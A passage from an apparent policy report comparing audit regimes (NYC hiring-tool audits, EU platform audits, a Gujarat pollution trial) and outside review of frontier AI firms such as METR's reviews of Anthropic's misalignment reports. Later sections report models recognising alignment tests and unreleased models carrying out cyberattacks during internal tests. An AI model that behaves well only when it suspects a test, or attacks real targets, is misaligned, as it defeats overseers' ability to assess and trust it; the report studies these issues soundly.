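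Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. The department confirms in its questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply and lawyers for rejected applicants can see the published results.

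### What the ratio leaves out

A hiring tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would be useless for finding good staff, but with enough applicants its impact ratios would all be close to 1. The ratios don't measure validity, which is whether the tool's choices predict how well people will do the job. The law doesn't require anyone to test validity, and it doesn't cover bias by age or disability.

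With few applicants, even the coin would often look biased. If two groups had 20 applicants each, the lower rate would be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 46% of the time by chance. With 500 applicants in each group, this would happen less than once in a thousand audits. The department's own worked example, a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", has this problem because one group contains only four people. Three of them score well, and if one of those three had scored badly, the group's ratio would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.67. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four people make up 2.4%.

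Audits of tools that score applicants, such as the CV-ranking tool, can also miss disparities among the top scorers, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median applicant. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men, then 2% of the women and 8% of the men get interviews. That is a ratio of 0.25, which the audit would not reveal.

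The audits also depend on applicants stating their sex and race, which many don't, and the department forbids auditors to infer the answers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and several had more applicants with missing details than with known ones.

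Applicants who don't state their race can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for black applicants would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was still 28%.

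Some audits had little to do with the tool. When an employer has too little data, the auditor may use data pooled from other employers or "test data", for which the department has set no requirements. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and in some of those the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Enough random scores will produce ratios near 1 for any tool. This seems to be the scheme's clearest failure, because anyone at the department who read the method could have spotted it.

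### Null compliance

Few employers have published an audit. In autumn 2023, for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent shops or warehouses, and the students couldn't see notices that employers sent by email. Even so, finding audits for only 5% of employers is very low, given that surveys suggest hiring software of this kind is widespread.

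The researchers don't conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers used the same tool, the law could require an audit only from the one that gave its score more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law or has no tool that needs one, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

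The AI Act requires a provider that decides its listed system isn't high-risk to write down its reasons and register the system, whereas an employer in New York can decide that it is outside the law without recording or reporting that decision.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that, in their experience, many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer in New York took down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search. This evidence fits selective publication better than a market full of fair tools, though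 it doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad audits.

In the larger collection from 2025, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is closer to the earlier study's than it seems. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the earlier study, and they occurred at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

### The Comptroller checks the checker

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and rechecked 32 companies that the department had already checked.

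According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones in the same material.

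All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits. The department was therefore checking employers that had made some effort and skipping those that had published nothing. The power-grid audits had the same gap, where the worst problems were in systems that companies had left off their lists.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first claim carries little weight because the department had hardly looked for violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm, DCI, sells the audits the law requires and had produced about a fifth of the reports in the 2025 collection.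 The department agreed to route complaints properly and involve the city's technical staff, but declined to find out why so few people complain or to set up a way of looking for violations without a complaint. Those refusals matter most because rejected applicants rarely know they have anything to complain about.

### Other governments have mostly avoided the audit

American states that have regulated hiring software since then have tended not to require audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two of these laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees about their use of AI. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, requires detailed notices. It also lets courts consider evidence of bias testing when someone sues, which gives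 employers a reason to test honestly without requiring them to publish anything.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess the AI's impact every year. Lawmakers postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one on notices and explanations, due to apply from January 2027. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers only the government's own systems. Before a department uses a system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete and publish an impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The department must also test for bias, tell people about the system and explain its decisions. Systems at higher levels also require outside peer review and a human to make the final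 decision.

### How the platform audits work

The European audits cover far more than a table of ratios. Very large services must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children (Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA). They also have many narrower duties, such as telling a user who reports a post what they decided.

In October 2023, the Commission adopted detailed rules for how auditors must work, in a delegated regulation. For each duty, the auditor chooses criteria, judges where mistakes are most likely and then gathers evidence. The auditor may check the platform's internal controls, test the service directly, or both. For example, the auditor could check the duty to reply to users by sampling reported posts and counting how many users received an answer. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff and algorithms. The auditor must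 reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use.

The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to reach a conclusion but must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

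If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may refuse a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe what it will do instead. The platform must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of the audit.

The EU's rules on auditor independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor can't advise the platform on the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. New York bars auditors who helped make the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it keeps no list of approved auditors. Both laws allow auditors to seek repeat work from the same client.

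### What the auditors found

Platforms have published three rounds of audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), each late in the year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two. KPMG is itself one of the main DSA auditors.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
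| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

The overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing services, because a platform that is slow to answer complaints would get the same negative opinion as one that ignores the law altogether. If an audit covered 30 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the overall opinion would be negative 84% of the time. In the second round, 19 of 23 opinions (83%) were negative.

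The results for individual duties are more useful. In the second round, services most often failed the duty to tell users promptly what the platform had decided about their report and how they could challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on this duty. Platforms can't easily dispute this finding, because an auditor can count late replies.

Some of the fall in negative conclusions is probably the steady improvement KPMG describes, but four of the services were new in the second round, and auditors may have changed as well as platforms. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, with the same auditor both times. It seems more likely that the auditor got much stricter than that Wikipedia got much worse in a year.

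The third round of reports came out in late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and they built a public library that AI assistants can search to help others navigate them. Auditors were also to check for the first time whether platforms that had signed the EU's code of conduct on disinformation were keeping their promises, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* in KPMG's magazine Compact.

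### Auditors without a benchmark

The audits are weakest on the systemic-risk duties, which matter most to the law's supporters. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked that the platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had matched each risk to some countermeasure. Hardly any auditor said whether the platform had judged a risk correctly.

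A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means. This left the platforms to set the standard by which auditors would judge them.

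The auditors say in their defence that the law gives them nothing to measure against. In its analysis, KPMG blames the "broad and subjective interpretation" of these articles and asks for more guidance. This is a fair complaint, because nobody has defined how much harm to public debate is acceptable. An accountant can say whether a company's revenue figure is right because accounting standards define revenue.

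The Commission has started to fill the gap. It published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026), it also now treats the disinformation code as a benchmark for the duty to reduce risks. The code binds only the platforms that signed it, and its signatories asked for this official status, so the audited companies still have a lot of influence over the benchmark.

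### X changes its auditor

A more serious complaint is that auditors decline to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission is already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members to do this in many cases, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. In the first round, auditors reached no conclusion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of Commission investigations. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

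FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, didn't follow this advice. Although the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, FTI concluded that X had failed to meet its duties on systemic risk. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and moderation affected those risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it.

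X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, and X received no negative conclusions that year. A company may change auditors for good reasons, and some EU laws require it to, but other auditors can see from this case that candour may lose them a client. The switch also accounts for part of the fall in negative conclusions across the industry.

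Auditors don't treat open investigations consistently. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. A reader who sees X's "negative" opinion could easily think that the auditor had found a violation.

By December 2025 the Commission hadn't said publicly whether auditors may withhold conclusions in this way. That month it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, after its own investigation. It can evidently enforce the law without the auditors, which may be why it has been slow to correct them.

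### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) use the term "third-party audit" only for audits by auditors who have no contract with the audited company. By that definition, neither New York nor the EU requires such audits. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audits in nine industries in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They expect auditors to be lenient if the audited company decides whether to rehire them, though they didn't measure this.

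The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which stayed under the existing audit system.

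In the other group, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee meant to cover the cost of doing the job properly. Soon after the auditors' visits, engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The trial found that under the old system, auditors chosen by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit.

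Factories in the reformed group also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. This average effect was modest and came mostly from the worst polluters. The auditors could not order a clean-up, so the most likely explanation is that factories with dangerous readings expected the regulator to punish them once it had an accurate report.

### Would the same reform work for software?

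The same conflict of interest exists in all three places. Gujarat is strong evidence that it can ruin an audit, but weaker evidence about how much any single change would help. The researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Gujarat's auditors were also small firms in a cheap market, while most DSA auditors belong to global networks with more reputation to lose.

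Gujarat's reform would transfer quite well to New York, because an impact ratio, like a chimney emissions reading, can be checked against a correct value. The department could assign auditors, pay them from a fee on employers, and recalculate a random sample of the ratios from the original applicant data. Anyone doing the recalculation would notice scores from a random number generator almost at once. But the reform would do nothing about employers that never commission an audit. The regulator in Gujarat knew which factories had to have one, while New York would first need a register of hiring tools.

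It would also not change what happens after an audit. Gujarat's factories had to meet a pollution limit and could be closed down by a regulator, whereas New York's employers have no limit to meet, so more honest audits might only produce more accurate tables. Combining New York's audit with a ban on discriminatory effects, like the one in Illinois, would bring the city closer to the conditions under which the trial reduced pollution.

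Assigning auditors at random would have stopped X from replacing FTI as its auditor, but it is harder to do for online platforms because there are few auditors to choose from. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, and once the rules excluded any firm that had recently advised a given platform, only one or two might be left. Funding is not an obstacle, because the Commission already charges very large platforms a yearly fee for supervision.

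Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an auditor's checks, would suit some of the duties. The team could, for example, draw its own sample of user reports and count the late replies. Back-checks would not suit systemic risk, because there is no standard to check against, and two honest auditors could disagree completely about whether a platform had done enough to protect public debate. If platforms could not choose their own auditors, the auditors would have one less reason to be lenient about systemic risk, but the Commission would still have to define what counts as enough.

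## Outside review of frontier AI companies

Outsiders who review frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, like the auditors of online platforms, have no benchmark for systemic risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Companies don't build such models for a particular use, which makes the models hard to certify and, in a different way, hard to audit.

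### Why neither procedure fits well

A certifier needs to know what a product is for. The FDA can ask how well software that reads CT scans did on a set of scans. But a general-purpose model may draft a letter, fix a program and operate someone's computer, and no set of tests represents all of these uses.

The models also change quickly. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by mid-August it had Mythos 5 and two unreleased successors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's staff already made heavy use of the more capable successor, Model 2, to write software and generate training data. A certificate required before sale would have come too late to cover this internal use. An unreleased model also carried out one of the cyberattacks that Anthropic disclosed from its internal tests.

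Audits work better for changing systems because they cover a period rather than a single version. Power-grid auditors can check against written requirements, such as patching deadlines, but a frontier AI company mostly writes its own safety policy and can revise it. An auditor can check whether the company followed the policy, but nobody has agreed how unlikely a catastrophe has to be or which tests would show that the risk is that low. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that cover model development (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026), but these certificates do not limit what a model may do.

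### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have mostly responded by requiring companies to write down how they manage risk and to disclose some of what they write.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Role of outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Expected under the Code of Practice, with exceptions |
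| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company must disclose how far it used them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Much as in California |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The provider doesn't need a certificate, a CE mark or anyone's approval before release.

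Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025. Most of the large Western developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each model, and tests the model both itself and through independent external evaluators. It can skip the external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a company could plausibly fail to find one, but the second exception also gives a company in a hurry little reason to search hard.

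SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, so the law covers models like Model 2 before release. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A company can comply without any outside review. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits.

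New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow SB 53 closely. The main difference is that the RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents.

Federal law doesn't seem to have displaced either state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't repeal them. Mowshowitz (2026) still discussed pre-emption as a proposal in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in late October 2026. He criticised a leaked draft bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden much state law, and he doubted that it was better than passing nothing.

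### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Most outside review of frontier companies therefore happens because a company agrees to it. METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done much of this work. In October 2026 it published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's latest risk report. Misalignment means a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend.

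Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) contains what engineers would call an assurance case. Anthropic makes eight linked claims about misalignment. It argues, for example, that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that known misalignment will probably do little harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. It bases this last claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

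Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low. In February it had called the risk "very low", and it attributed the change to the cyberattacks during its tests, SiliconANGLE reported.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they didn't have the access to Anthropic's systems that METR's staff received later. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept its conclusions.

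The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a long secret plan can't cause a catastrophe that way, whatever its goals are. This is a good reason to think the risk was low, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

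Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. If they are right, Anthropic could write much the same report about a more dangerous model, so its conclusion of "low" risk is weaker evidence than it seems.

The public version of the report also omits examples that METR could read. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This seems to be the best argument for outside review in this episode, and it only required letting three people read the full text. However, reviewers can't learn from a company's full report what the company left out of it.

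METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, such as its own test results. A pass-or-fail certificate would have recorded a pass both times and left out the reviewers' doubts.

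### Four levels of assurance

METR's reviews vary widely in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much work went into a conclusion. The levels extend the distinction accountants make between limited and reasonable assurance.

| Level | Access and evidence | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited assessment, mostly of particular systems, that relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, at the top of current practice |
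| AAL-2 | Months of deep access to non-public information, staff interviews, and a review of governance and security as well as models | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer of the company's assumptions taken for granted | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

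METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, appears to be at about the first level. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

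The October review of the risk report used even narrower evidence, though it covered a broader question. METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic is closer to AAL-2. Since mid-October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risk, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

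Nobody can offer AAL-4 yet because auditors can't rule out deception. An auditor would have to know that the company hadn't trained another model on undisclosed computers, and that its staff were using the same model the auditor tested. If a utility leaves a relay off its list, someone can find it by walking around the substation, but auditors of AI companies would need reliable ways to trace what every large cluster of chips had been doing. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research on such methods.

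They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, if an auditor found a model safe partly because it couldn't reach the internet, the finding would expire as soon as the company connected the model. By contrast, a European certificate for a biometric system stays valid for up to four years unless the notified body suspends or withdraws it.

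### Who should do the checking, and of what?

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing a whole company rather than one model at a time. The danger depends on the model, the computers it runs on and the people who decide what it may do. A model can also cause harm inside the company, as Anthropic's incidents showed. In its June progress report, METR (2026) calls regular risk assessments of a company "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing a single model when it goes public. With regular assessments, the reviewer also doesn't have to finish in the ten days before a launch.

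An auditor of the whole company can examine people as well as software. Bodkin and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. They propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to stop the work and any release that depends on it until someone could. The auditor would have to judge what counts as understanding, as the examiner of a doctoral thesis does, but this is easier than judging whether a model has hidden goals.

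The case for independent certification is that buyers need something simpler than an audit report. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026) compares AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell a careful company from a careless one with the same advertising, they won't pay more for care. A company that publishes its product's weaknesses also helps its rivals and anyone who wants to sue it. In one survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

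A certificate that buyers trusted would let companies profit from being careful. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to depend on independently verified results in real use, because good test scores don't show that a system helps anyone. This could work well for a specific product, such as a chatbot that books hospital appointments, where a certifier can count missed appointments. It is much harder for the underlying model, because different customers may use it for very different tasks, such as booking appointments or writing malware.

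Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a third proposal in 2026. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, governments would require AI developers to have government-licensed private regulators verify their compliance. The government would decide what results it wants, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. This addresses a weakness of ordinary regulation, because governments pay less than AI companies and tend to write rules more slowly than companies release models. A government could also revoke the licence of a lenient private regulator, whereas no one has that power over METR.

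However, Europe's notified bodies are already private firms designated by governments, and one of them certified PIP's breast implants for years. Licensing verifiers wouldn't prevent a repeat unless the government regularly rechecked their work, as the researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat. That would take a good deal of technical expertise, so the proposal saves the government less effort than it first appears to.

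Governments could instead do the work themselves. According to a UK government factsheet, the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release and works with the national cybersecurity agency and defence scientists. Private auditors can't easily get secret information about weapons or foreign hackers, and a public body doesn't need the company as a client. AISI tests models in cooperation with their developers, while the EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act to demand access to a general-purpose model and to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints.

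Public testers make mistakes too. After agents in its own cyber tests acted against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. By October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident is a fair reason to improve security, but hardly a reason to leave the tests to companies, since Anthropic had similar incidents.

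### Capture, secrecy, cost and measurement

Critics doubt that an outsider can stay independent while working inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

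The comparison with banks seems too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Still, METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which X's second auditor did not do for X on the duties under investigation. This is decent evidence that METR isn't simply a friendly reviewer. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR's findings threatened to delay a valuable release, because nobody has seen that happen.

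METR avoids the problem of fees by working unpaid, but it still depends on companies for access. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, sets a baseline of independence, access and transparency. A legal right of access would probably do more than any of these, because a company couldn't then punish a critical reviewer by choosing another.

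Secrecy is harder to deal with. On 5 November METR published its first assessment with extensive access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and it would be a good safety reason for secrecy, but a company with valuable trade secrets would also want the evidence redacted.

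The redacted evidence bears on an important disagreement between Anthropic and METR, so outsiders can't check who is right. Anthropic had reported, with less confidence than before, that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, the point at which it thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in mid-July, but the reviewers thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

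METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Brundage and colleagues propose going further by giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This seems a sensible compromise because regulators can then act on the evidence without competitors seeing it.

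Audits at AAL-2 would take months, and frontier companies don't wait for them. METR's November review covered models dated 15 July. METR published its October review 97 days after that date, and by then it had already evaluated a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Companies that spend billions on computers can easily afford audits, and SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small developers from its main duties. Reviewers are scarce, because few people outside the companies understand the models well enough to find fault with them. Embedded reviewers reduce the delay because they don't have to start from nothing each time.

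The most basic objection is that the science isn't ready. American bank regulators have long required banks to check their financial models, but their revised 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents as too "novel and rapidly evolving". An auditor who carefully measures the wrong thing may create false confidence. But some useful review doesn't require an agreed pass mark. METR noticed without one that a missing survey answer isn't a "no", and that an argument's conclusion went further than its evidence supported. Reviewers can do this kind of work now, but they can't yet certify that a model is safe, and people should be concerned if a reviewer offers to.

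### When a model suspects a test

Measurement gets harder still if a model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Regulators had the same problem with Volkswagen's diesels, but engineers had deliberately written that software to detect the test, whereas a model may learn to do so in training without anyone intending it.

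The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a set of tests would expose such a model 90% of the time if it didn't recognise them. A well-aligned model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to

0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the tests 90% of the time and then behaves perfectly. It passes in those cases and in a tenth of the others, or 91% of the time in all. A pass now leaves the chance of misalignment at

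0.1 × 0.91 ÷ (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9) ≈ 9.2%

An assessor learns almost nothing from a clean result if the model recognised the tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the model would probably recognise those too.

A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Some models may also raise the possibility of a test during ordinary work, which would make their suspicion less useful for distinguishing tests from real use. To find out whether suspicion affects behaviour, researchers would have to compare how a model acts when it does and doesn't suspect a test, which is difficult if it nearly always does. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. Its main disagreement was that awareness of tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its case the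 possibility that such awareness was more common than it believed.

This problem affects both certificates and audits that depend on tests, because a notified body that tests a model before sale and an auditor who tests it every year could both be seeing only its best behaviour. Tests are still worth running, since the AISI and Anthropic incidents show that models can misbehave during them too. Auditors can instead examine logs of what the model did during ordinary work, when nothing indicated that it was being tested. But a log that shows no misbehaviour is good evidence only if the company recorded everything that mattered, and METR doubted whether Anthropic's monitoring did so.

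## Meeting both kinds of regime: a worked example

Most companies that use AI buy it from someone else. A company that uses the same software on both sides of the Atlantic has to satisfy both European product law and American auditors. Suppose a power company runs one control room in Spain and another in Texas. It buys an AI tool and installs it on its own servers in both rooms. The tool ranks incoming alarms by urgency and suggests actions, such as opening a circuit breaker or moving load to another line, and the operator decides whether to act.

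### Who owes what

| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider under the AI Act | The vendor | Assess the tool, declare that it conforms, monitor it after sale |
| Manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | The vendor | Show that the tool is secure and fix its flaws |
| Deployer under the AI Act | The company, in Spain | Follow the vendor's instructions, have competent staff oversee the tool, keep its logs |
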